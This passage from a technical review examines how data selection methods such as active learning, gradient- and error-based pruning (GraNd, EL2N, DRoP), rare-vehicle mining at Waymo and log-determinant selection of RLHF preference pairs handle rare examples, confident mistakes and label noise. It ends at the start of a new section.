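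Silcock and Löwe suggest that the results differed because the classifier was better on AG News than on hate speech, though they caution that two datasets can't settle it. On AG News, 50 to 60% of the unlabelled articles that the classifier placed in the target class belonged there. On hate speech the figure was around 10%, and the boundary drawn by such a classifier is a poor guide to where other hateful comments will be. The balanced versions of discriminative active learning, which use the classifier's predictions to divide the pool, provide separate evidence for this explanation. They found more target articles than the original method on AG News, but the v2 version found fewer target comments than the original on hate speech.

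A team can estimate this figure as it works by labelling a sample of what the classifier flags. A low figure is a warning against relying on uncertainty. A high figure is only limited reassurance, because a classifier can be right about nearly everything it flags and still be confidently wrong about one cluster, as with the circle beside the X. To find such a cluster, the team needs to label examples that the model didn't choose. In the hate-speech pool, where the omitted groups made up 0.76% of the candidates, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of their comments about 90% of the time. The chance would be 3% for a kind of comment that makes up one in ten thousand candidates, and zero for a kind that nobody collected.

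## Hard examples and large gradients: image classes and road vehicles

When a model is confidently wrong about an unlabelled comment, the comment may never reach an annotator. In data pruning, every example already has a label, so these mistakes are easy to find by comparing the label with the prediction. Pruning aims to shrink the training set while losing as little accuracy as possible. The best-known methods score examples by the size of their gradients or errors and keep the highest-scoring ones, so confident mistakes rank near the top. In image experiments, these methods do favour examples from rare groups. They also favour mislabelled examples, and a model trained on the highest-scoring examples can perform worse on the rare groups than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

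### Scoring images by their errors

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two scores. GraNd is the average length of an example's gradient, and EL2N is the average length of its error vector:

$$\text{GraNd}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\lVert\nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert, \qquad \text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\lVert p_w(x)-y\rVert .$$

Here $p_w(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that a network with weights $w$ predicts, and $y$ has a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class. Unlike expected gradient length, GraNd and EL2N use the recorded label, and they average over training runs started from different random weights.

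The case for GraNd is that removing an example from one training step changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has little influence at that step. An example with a long gradient may also have little influence, because long gradients can cancel each other out.

To prune a data set, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for a few epochs (passes through the data), averaged the scores, deleted the lowest-scoring images and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. With EL2N, they could delete half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while losing at most about a percentage point. The few epochs of training before scoring turned out to be necessary. An early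 version of the paper reported that GraNd worked even on untrained networks, but Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not replicate this, and the original result came from a software bug.

With two classes, EL2N equals $\sqrt2\,(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. An input like case B, with a predicted failure probability of 0.001, scores 1.413 if it is recorded as a failure, just under the maximum of 1.414. An input like case A scores 0.707 whether or not it failed. So B now outranks A, but only if the failure occurred and was recorded. An input like B that did not fail scores 0.0014 and is among the first to be pruned. Pruning could then keep one failure and delete the 999 harmless inputs that resemble it, which would teach the new model that such inputs usually fail.

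### Why a small group should have long gradients

Training reduces the average loss, and a small group contributes little to an average. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, turned this into a result about gradients. They studied the pruning of network weights, not of training data, but the result concerns the network before anyone prunes it. Suppose that the data consist of two groups with $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples and average gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$. When training has converged to a minimum, the total gradient is zero:

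$$n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert}{\lVert g_a\rVert} = \frac{n_a}{n_b}.$$

If group $b$ makes up 5% of the data, its average gradient is 19 times as large as the other group's, unless both are zero. Tran and colleagues found the same trend in face photographs of five ethnic groups, the largest making up 42% of the images and the smallest 7%.

This result doesn't prove that GraNd favours small groups. It is about the length of a group's average gradient at the end of training, while GraNd averages the lengths of individual gradients near the beginning. In a large group, long individual gradients may point in opposite directions, which would make their average short.

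Experiments on early training give more direct support. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports that, on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the minority lagged at first and then caught up. At the strongest imbalance, 1%, catching up took 157% extra training for one network design and 280% for another. Rare examples should therefore still have large errors when a pruning method scores them.

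### Finding a rare group without learning it

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning scores on ten data sets in which a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, one of these data sets, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can classify most birds correctly from the background alone. The rare groups are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. EL2N identified such rare combinations much better than chance on all five data sets used for that comparison.

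The researchers then kept 40% of each data set, trained a classifier on it, and measured accuracy on whichever group did worst. Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores beat random selection on six data sets, tied on one and lost on three. It raised worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds, but lowered it from 77.4% to 63.0% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

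When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only a few per cent of the data, selections of high-scoring examples did badly on several data sets, even though they had the most even mix of groups. To find out why, they fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they took. On Waterbirds and a set of artificial street scenes, training on the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than training on random ones. So a selection can contain plenty of rare examples and still teach the model little about them, as uncertainty sampling did with hate speech. Paul and colleagues also saw accuracy fall sharply at extreme pruning levels. They suspected that a training set of only the examples with the largest errors leaves out whole subpopulations.

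A high detection rate can also be misleading when the group is small, because most of the flagged examples may come from outside it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a different signal, based on how fragile a trained model's prediction is. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the birds pictured outside their usual habitat and less than 8% of the others. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to these rare groups.

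### Class quotas with random choice inside each class

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five pruning methods with random pruning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and measured accuracy on the worst class as well as average accuracy. The classes in these benchmarks are equal or similar in size, so the worst class is hard rather than rare.

Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps images whose predicted probabilities fluctuate during training, had the widest gap between average and worst-class accuracy. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was arguably the best, but its accuracy on the worst class was very low. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed every image from some classes.

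GraNd performed better than that, up to a point. The table shows average and worst-class accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 when each method kept 80%, 50% or 30% of the images. A model trained on the full data set had an average accuracy of 70.0% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.8%.

| Selection | 80% kept: average / worst | 50% kept: average / worst | 30% kept: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
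| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
| GraNd with class quotas | 68.7 / 36.3 | 55.9 / 30.1 | 35.5 / 15.0 |
| Random with class quotas | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

Light pruning with GraNd improved accuracy on the worst class, even compared with training on the full data set. But at 30%, accuracy on the worst class was half as high with GraNd as with random pruning. On TinyImageNet at 30%, it fell to 1.0% with GraNd and 8.7% with random pruning.

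The quotas in the last two rows are the DRoP method. It first trains a preliminary model and measures $r_k$, the share of held-out images of class $k$ that the model gets right. To keep a fraction $d$ of the whole data set, it keeps a fraction

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

of class $k$, where $N_k$ is the size of the class and $N$ the size of the data set. Suppose there are two classes of 500 images, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the aim is to keep half. Then $Z$ is 0.25, and the method keeps 100 images of the easy class and 400 of the hard one. If a quota exceeds the whole class, the method keeps the whole class and shares the surplus among the others.

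With half of CIFAR-100 and these quotas, choosing images at random within each class raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3% but lowered average accuracy by about six points. Choosing them by GraNd under the same quotas gave a worst-class accuracy of only 30.1%, so the difference between the two methods came from which images each kept within the classes.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional example. Two equally large classes follow bell curves. The easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is a single threshold. The threshold with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. A threshold closer to the easy class makes both error rates 9.1%. Training produces that threshold if the data contain one easy example for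 every two hard ones, which matches the ratio of the standard deviations.

But the examples kept within each class have to be a random sample. A method that deletes the examples nearest the class means also removes more of the easy class, because that class is more tightly packed. This shifts the class proportions in the right direction but doesn't move the threshold, because the threshold's best position depends on the examples where the classes overlap, and the method deletes none of those. Random deletion does remove easy-class examples from the overlap, so the hard class gains weight there.

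A toy model with two bell curves can't establish that the same thing happens in a deep network, though the CIFAR-100 results fit it. The method also needs predefined classes, so flatbed trailers labelled only as "vehicle" would get no separate quota. On Waterbirds, quotas for the four combinations of bird and background also improved performance on the worst group, but the researchers knew the combinations in advance.

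### Rare vehicles and hard ones

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) worked on that problem at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. Their detector locates vehicles in laser scans. Fewer than 4% of the vehicles in Waymo's public data set are more than seven metres long. Even when trained on all the labels, a detector had an average precision of 0.602 on these large vehicles and 0.900 on ordinary ones.

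The method begins with a detector trained on a labelled tenth of the data. The detector runs on the rest, and for each vehicle it finds, the researchers extract the internal features that the network computed. They then fit a normalising flow to these features, which is a model that learns a reversible mapping $f$ from a complicated distribution to a standard bell curve. The density at a feature vector $x$ is

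$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{bell}}\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The first term is the height of the bell curve where $x$ lands, and the second corrects for how much the mapping stretches the space around $x$. The rarity score is $-\log p(x)$. Annotators label the vehicles with the highest scores, software labels the rest, and the detector is retrained.

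The score doesn't depend on whether the detector's prediction is correct or confident, so a vehicle that the detector gets wrong with high confidence can still rank high. But a vehicle that the detector misses altogether has no features to score.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare vehicles from hard ones. A distant or half-hidden car returns few laser points, and more examples of such cars would not supply the missing information. A flatbed trailer in plain view is hard only because the detector was trained on so few. Disagreement among separately trained models can come from either cause. Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors from different starting weights and ranked vehicles by the variance of the detectors' confidence. They also repeated the ranking after removing vehicles that were 50 metres or more away or had 200 or fewer laser points.

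Each method chose 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of the unlabelled ones. The researchers used length as a check on rarity.

| How the vehicles were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% |
| Ensemble disagreement, hard cases removed | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, hard cases removed | 31.9% |

Selecting examples by ensemble disagreement yielded five times as many large vehicles as selecting at random, and removing the hard cases nearly doubled the share of large vehicles among the selected examples. Selecting by density yielded an even higher share.

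One comparison, which comes close to using an error score like EL2N, used the true labels to pick the vehicles on which the detector was wrong or unsure. Training on those gave an average precision of 0.341 on large vehicles, compared with 0.483 after training on the low-density vehicles. The errors were mostly on hard vehicles, and labelling more hard vehicles didn't help. With twice the labelling budget and a stronger automatic labeller, the combined method matched a detector trained on all the labels.

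This is good evidence that error and rarity are different in laser scans, where occlusion causes many errors. The two might coincide more often in a data set with little occlusion. Unusual length is only one kind of rarity, and the experiment didn't test which missed vehicles would cause a crash.

### Naming the rare scenes

More recent work on driving data often starts by describing what the training data lacks. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, looked for outliers among objects cropped from more than 40,000 images, had a vision-language model caption them, and sorted them by whether the captions matched a list of concepts. Training on a random tenth of the data plus a tenth chosen for motorcycles and bicycles gave an average precision of 34.6% on motorcycles and 11.2% on bicycles, compared with 31.1% and 7.5% for a random fifth. When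 the chosen tenth targeted rare objects in general, the results were hardly better than for the random fifth (31.2% and 7.8%). Tsujimoto did not compare these selections with hard-example mining.

*WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo data set of unusual driving situations, applies a similar approach to logs from millions of miles of driving. It uses rules and multimodal language models to find scenes in 11 categories, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in and debris on the road. People can consider danger when they choose the categories, but none of the scores in this section includes a judgement about danger.

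Rarity can also be measured by counting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each element of a driving scene by $\log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element and $\alpha$ is a small constant. An element that appears in ten of 100,000 images scores about 9.2, and one that appears in half of them scores about 0.7. A correction for the number of objects keeps crowded but ordinary streets from scoring high. A shop sign and an obstacle that are equally rare get the same score.

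When the pool contains too few examples of something, a simulator can supply more. *M4World* (2026) describes a simulator that generated clips of a truck hauling trees. Adding the clips to the training data improved recall on the truck and left ordinary detection about as good as before.

### Wrong labels look like rare failures

A few of the rarest vehicles that Jiang and colleagues found were boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly. Such mistakes are a much bigger problem for scores based on error or gradient length, because these scores rank examples by how far the label is from the prediction.

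Suppose a data set of 100,000 examples contains 100 real failures, and the model gives each a probability of 0.001. Suppose also that 1% of the labels are wrong, and that the model gives each of those 1,000 labels the same probability. All 1,100 examples have an EL2N score of 1.413, but only one in eleven is a real failure.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained networks at each step on the top-ranked tenth of a random batch. In some runs, they had replaced 10% of the labels at random, and the large majority of examples chosen for large losses or gradients had wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with these noisy labels, selection by gradient length ended with 4% accuracy, while uniform selection reached 50%. With the original labels, the figures were 42% and 54%, so the noisy labels widened the gap from 12 to 46 percentage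 points. A version of gradient selection that used importance sampling reached 48% with the noisy labels.

A separate test used all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the other 80. Selecting images by gradient length again picked a larger proportion from the rare classes than their share of the data. Selection by this score can therefore favour rare classes and also fill the training set with errors.

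The available remedies can discard rare failures along with the errors. Paul and colleagues found that the best-performing 40% subset of CIFAR-10 left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, even with the original labels, and more when they randomised some labels. Those 500 are the top 1% of the training set, where failures that the model confidently misses would be. They advise caution about removing such examples without a validation set, since one may be the only example of its kind.

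Mindermann and colleagues proposed a subtler filter. They train a second model on held-out data and rank examples by the difference between two losses:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \ell_{\text{current}}(x,y) - \ell_{\text{held-out}}(x,y).$$

If the label is wrong, neither model can predict it. If both give it a probability of 0.001, both losses are 6.9 and the score is zero. When this score was used to choose training examples, the network reached 60% accuracy on the noisy version of CIFAR-100. But a correctly labelled failure also scores zero if the held-out data contain nothing like it. In the test with rare classes, the method selected somewhat fewer rare examples than uniform sampling did. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that an unbiased held-out set might prevent this, but building one requires knowing which groups it should contain.

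Tracking each example for longer may better separate rare failures from wrong labels. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that tracks the mean and spread of each example's predictions over 30 epochs. When the method deleted half of a data set with 10,000 mislabelled examples, only 116 of the mislabelled examples remained. Those label errors were random, however, and if the network never learns a rare failure, its predictions for that example might follow the same pattern as those for a mislabelled one. It is hard to judge from pruning benchmarks how often this matters in practice, because *Data Pruning* (2026) notes that few of these experiments include explicit label noise.

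### What the length of a gradient measures

For a logistic model, the length of the gradient is the size of the error times the size of the input. For inputs of the same size, it measures difficulty, meaning how badly the current model predicts the recorded label. Rarity increases it only indirectly, when the model does badly on an example because it has seen few like it. A rare truck that the detector already recognises has a short gradient, while a common car behind a hedge can have a long one. A density score measures rarity more directly, but it also depends on the features the model has learned.

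A gradient's length also doesn't show the direction of the change. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* that one update to a language model can damage its general abilities while another of equal length leaves them intact. Their method instead selects examples by the angle between gradients.

The length of a gradient does not depend on how severe the failure was. If the model gave two recorded failures the same probability and the inputs are the same size, their gradients are equally long, even if the car clipped a cone in one and hit a cyclist in the other. Multiplying each loss by the harm would scale its gradient by the same factor, but it would also amplify the effect of a label that wrongly records a death.

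## Log-determinant coverage in preference data for language models

Log-determinant coverage, unlike gradient length, takes the direction of an example into account. Researchers have applied it widely to preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers from a language model and developers train models on those choices. Generating another answer costs far less than paying somebody to judge it, so developers can generate many answers and select which pairs people see. A theorem published in 1960 shows that selecting pairs by log-determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty over all the candidate pairs, however rare some of them are. But rare, dangerous requests can violate the theorem's conditions, and recent studies of preference selection mostly report averages, which would hide poor results on those requests.

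### How comparisons train a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping its behaviour close to that of the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

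Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In this model, the chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%.

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and the answer. Write $z$ for the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on $z$. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, each labelled pair contributes

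$$J = p(1-p)\,z z^\top$$

to the information matrix. A pair is informative if the answers differ a lot and the model can't tell which one people will prefer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, draw a comparison with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

### Choosing one pair, then a batch

With $\Lambda$ as the information collected so far, the log-determinant gain from one more pair simplifies to

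$$\log\det(\Lambda+J)-\log\det\Lambda = \log\!\big(1+p(1-p)\,z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z\big).$$

The term $z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z$ is the variance of the predicted score gap. The greedy method therefore picks the pair with the largest product of this variance and $p(1-p)$. It then adds that pair to $\Lambda$, which lowers the value of every similar pair.

Annotators usually work through pairs in batches. The greedy method can fill a batch without waiting for labels, because its formula uses the model's predictions rather than the labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) relies on a classical result that such a batch achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Its algorithm collects pairs of attempts at a task until the determinant would grow by a set factor, then looks for a smaller set of comparisons that reaches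 the same determinant. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version earned the highest reward and needed far fewer comparisons than labelling every pair. The task's reward function, rather than human annotators, supplied the preferences.

Shen and colleagues tested the approach on language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared eight selection rules on two data sets, computing the information matrix from the inputs to the network's last layer. Two log-determinant rules gave the best and most stable results. One uses only the new batch, and the other also includes the pairs already labelled.

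If annotators rank four answers at a time from a list of 100, there are already 3.9 million possible questions. Thekumparampil and colleagues make the method usable with billions of candidates by searching only a random subset of the questions at each step of the optimisation.

### Why a rare direction gets its share

The theorem, by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, describes the best way to divide a labelling budget. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of labels that goes to candidate pair $i$, and leave out the factor $p(1-p)$ for now, as in a linear model. The information per label is then $V_\pi=\sum_i \pi_i z_i z_i^\top$. If the candidates span all $d$ feature dimensions, these three conditions are equivalent:

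$$\pi \text{ maximises } \log\det V_\pi \iff \pi \text{ minimises } \max_i z_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}z_i \iff \max_i z_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}z_i = d .$$

With $n$ labels and a noise variance of 1, the largest variance of any predicted score gap is therefore $d/n$, and no other division of the labels makes it smaller.

The proof uses the fact that shifting a little weight to candidate $i$ changes the log-determinant at a rate that depends on $z_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}z_i$. The average of these values, weighted by $\pi$, is always $d$, so the largest is at least $d$. If a candidate's value exceeded $d$, giving that candidate more weight would increase the determinant. At the maximum, therefore, no value exceeds $d$, and the largest is exactly $d$.

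This argument does not depend on how many candidates lie in a given direction, so the theorem is the strongest reply to the objection that selection for information neglects rare cases. Suppose a pool has 99,900 pairs along one direction and 100 along another at right angles to it, all with $z$ of length 1. With 1,000 labels, log-determinant selection assigns 500 to each direction, and the variance is 0.002 in both. Random sampling assigns an average of one label to the rare direction.

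*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from single feature vectors to lists of answers that people rate or rank together. In one extreme case, only one of $L$ lists contains an answer with a certain feature. Uniform sampling reaches that list once in $L$ rounds on average, and the paper's bound on the largest squared error becomes proportional to $dL/n$. Under the optimal design, the bound is proportional to $d^2/n$, whatever the number of lists. With three features and 1,000 lists, the bounds are $3{,}000/n$ and $9/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

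### Too few labels, missing answers and shared features

In the two-direction example, 100 rare pairs receive 500 labels, so annotators judge each pair five times. The theorem allows repeated labels, but many data sets have only one per pair. The rare direction would then get at most 100 labels and have a variance of 0.01, which is still far lower than with random sampling.

A shortage of labels does more damage. Each comparison adds information along a single direction, so $n$ labels can cover at most $n$ directions. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 4,096 features, so 1,000 comparisons leave at least 3,096 independent directions with no information beyond the prior. Real answers may differ mainly along a few hundred directions, but a rare kind of failure could well lie along another.

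The guarantee also covers only pairs in the pool, so it excludes any dangerous answer too rare to appear among the few that developers sample per prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model trained to maximise a learned reward may start producing answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. The design guarantees a limit on variance only for the old answers.

The method can miss a pair even when it is in the pool. Suppose one user asks how to poison rats and another asks how to poison a colleague, and the candidate responses to each are a detailed answer and a refusal. If the two responses differ by the same features in both cases, the reward model must predict the same preference for both. A thousand labels favoring the detailed answer to the rat question would also make the variance tiny for the colleague question, and the model would confidently predict a preference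 for the detailed answer there too. The theorem would still hold, because it limits variance within the model and assumes that the model is right.

### Pairs that the model thinks are settled

Putting the factor $p(1-p)$ back in weakens the guarantee. The design now limits the variance multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so the variance itself can be as large as

$$\frac{d}{n\,p(1-p)} .$$

At a predicted preference of 50%, this limit is $4d/n$. At 99.9%, it is about $1{,}001\,d/n$, or 250 times as large. The extra variance hardly matters if the prediction is correct, because the score can change a lot while the preference stays near 100%. But if the prediction is badly wrong, the method gives little weight to comparisons that would reveal the error.

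Section one's numerical example showed that a first label in an unseen but confidently predicted direction can add no more information than the 1,001st in a familiar one. Extending the example shows how long the greedy rule neglects the confident direction. With a prior precision of 1 in each direction, feature differences of length 1, and predictions that stay at 50% in the familiar direction and 99.9% in the confident one, the rule keeps the familiar direction about 997 labels ahead. Out of 1,000 labels, the confident direction gets one or two. Out of 10,000, it gets about 4,500, close to the equal share that the theorem guarantees in the long run.

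A real reward model has many directions, and log-determinant selection would label nearly a thousand pairs along each direction with uncertain predictions before labelling the first pair along the confident direction. With 100 uncertain directions, that takes almost 100,000 labels. If one pair in a thousand in the pool lies along the confident direction, random sampling would have labelled about 100 of those pairs by then.

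The simplest remedy is to leave the factor out, as Mukherjee and colleagues do and as *FisherSFT* does in effect, though this loses some efficiency on ordinary pairs. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which chooses annotators as well as conversations, keeps the nonlinear preference model and notes that designs based on a linear approximation are not guaranteed to be optimal. But keeping the factor means estimating $p$ from the current model, and according to Liu and colleagues, researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. A team worried about confident mistakes has a reason to leave the factor out despite the lost efficiency.

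Some evidence also suggests that lopsided pairs are more useful than the chess comparison implies. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers with 30 open-weight language models and tested several ways to choose two answers per prompt. One rule picked the pair with the most uncertain preference. Two new rules favored pairs with a large gap in quality. The first drew plausible scores at random and took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, while the second took the pair whose gap could plausibly be largest. The new rules gave better results than the uncertainty rule and the other established methods, for both reward models and fine-tuned language models. With as little as a sixth of the labels, they matched or beat the results from earlier data sets.

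These results concern how useful examples are for training, which differs from how much information they provide about the reward model's weights. A clear contrast between a good and a bad answer may help a language model even if anyone could predict the label. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the annotator. The selection rules they describe don't include log-determinant selection, so their results don't show how it would have ranked.

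### Getting every preference right

Reducing variance is also an indirect way to get what developers want. Under the optimal design for the linear model, every pair that receives labels has the same variance, $d/n$, so a labeled pair of jokes gets the same precision as a labeled pair of replies to someone who has taken an overdose. Recent work has replaced variance with targets closer to what developers want, but harm is not one of them.

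Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the reward model to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool. They object that log-determinant designs consider only how wide a confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. If the interval for a score gap runs from 2 to 6, the first answer is almost certainly better, and narrowing the interval won't change the prediction. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but leaves the preference open. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

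$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z| ,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated gap. The two intervals above have remaining uncertainties of −2 and 0.5.

This can save many labels. Zhao and Jun analyse $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small score gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while their rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

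In principle, the goal covers rare pairs, since a single wrong preference counts as a failure however unusual the prompt. But the labels go mainly to pairs where people barely prefer one answer to the other. A confident mistake about a dangerous answer would be labeled only if the interval for the estimated difference between the two answers were wide enough to include zero.

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data set of human preferences. They trained a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, adding 50 pairs at a time and repeating the experiment 50 times. The rule produced the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Log-determinant selection did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to the log-determinant method ignoring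 the labels, although their formula for it uses the current estimate of the preferences.

They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The new rule had a higher average score than all five alternatives from both judges. Its lead over log-determinant selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

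A synthetic test of their other algorithm, which plans whole rounds of labels, bears more directly on neglect. The pool had 60 easy pairs spread over many directions and 40 hard pairs that shared one extra direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and left wide intervals for many of the easy ones. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer preferences than any other method, including log-determinant selection. Covering many directions therefore helps when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in one place. But the easy pairs were a majority of the pool, so the test shows neglect of whole directions, not of rare ones.

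### Aiming at the final language model

A correct reward model is only a means to a better language model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for their effect on the language model that DPO produces. They measure its quality by average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $n$ comparisons come from a design $D$, the shortfall from the best achievable quality is at most a constant times

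$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

and they prove a lower bound of the same form. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how well the chosen pairs cover each direction, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its (generalised) inverse. The matrix $I$ describes how much the language model's own answers vary in each direction, averaged over prompts and over the answers it gives. Frequency therefore comes back in through $I$.

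Suppose, for example, that every prompt has some pairs of answers that differ in a common direction and others that differ in a rare one, and that these directions have weights of 0.999 and 0.001 in $I$. Minimising the trace divides the labels in proportion to the square roots of the weights, so the rare direction gets 3.1% of them. That is more than the 0.1% it would get in proportion to its weight, but much less than the half it would get under log-determinant selection. The trace criterion gives the rare direction so few labels because errors there hardly affect average quality, which is the wrong objective if that direction separates safe answers from lethal ones.

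The theory also assumes that every prompt has two candidate answers that differ noticeably in each direction the model has to learn. A direction that matters only for a handful of unusual prompts violates this assumption.

In simulations, Han and colleagues compared their design with choosing answers uniformly at random and with choosing them in proportion to how often the starting model gives them. The frequency-based rule did badly, even though the target was average quality. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, using 175 comparisons selected from 1,000 prompts. In a second film-review test, they picked one pair from eight answers for each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave a better balance between reward and drift than arbitrary selections did.

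They then trained Pythia-2.8B, another open-weight model, on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's training data. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the data set's preferred answers, and it favored the model's answers more often when the trace criterion had chosen the training pairs than when the selection was arbitrary. This held for both training-set sizes and all three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. The language-model experiments had no log-determinant baseline, so they don't show whether the trace criterion is better than the log-determinant in practice.

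### What the experiments measure

The studies pursue different goals, and their main results are averages or totals.

| Study | What the selection aims at | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Correct rankings, through the largest prediction error | Number of wrongly ordered pairs |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Correct ranking of a large set of answers | Share of wrongly ordered pairs |
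| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Low regret, the reward lost while learning | Reward and number of comparisons |
| Zhao and Jun | The correct preference for every pair | Average accuracy, average judge scores, share of settled preferences |
| Han and colleagues | Quality of the final language model | Average reward and win rates |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Useful training data | Benchmark scores |

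None of these main results separates rare or safety-critical prompts from the rest. Zhao and Jun, and Han and colleagues, had some relevant prompts in their tests because Anthropic's data set includes comparisons about harmlessness, but they combined them with ordinary requests for help. In their review, Liu and colleagues observe that most RLHF methods optimise averages, and they list the stronger guarantees that safety-critical uses may need as an open problem.

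This work therefore does not measure how log-determinant selection affects coverage of rare, dangerous prompts. The theorem gives a good reason to expect better coverage than random sampling when the features separate those prompts from harmless ones and the budget is large. But the factor $p(1-p)$ gives a reason to expect worse coverage when the reward model is confidently wrong and labels are few. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to hold out enough dangerous prompts of each kind to measure an error rate, then compare both versions of the log-determinant with random sampling at the same budget.

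## Reinforcement learning prompts chosen for mixed outcomes

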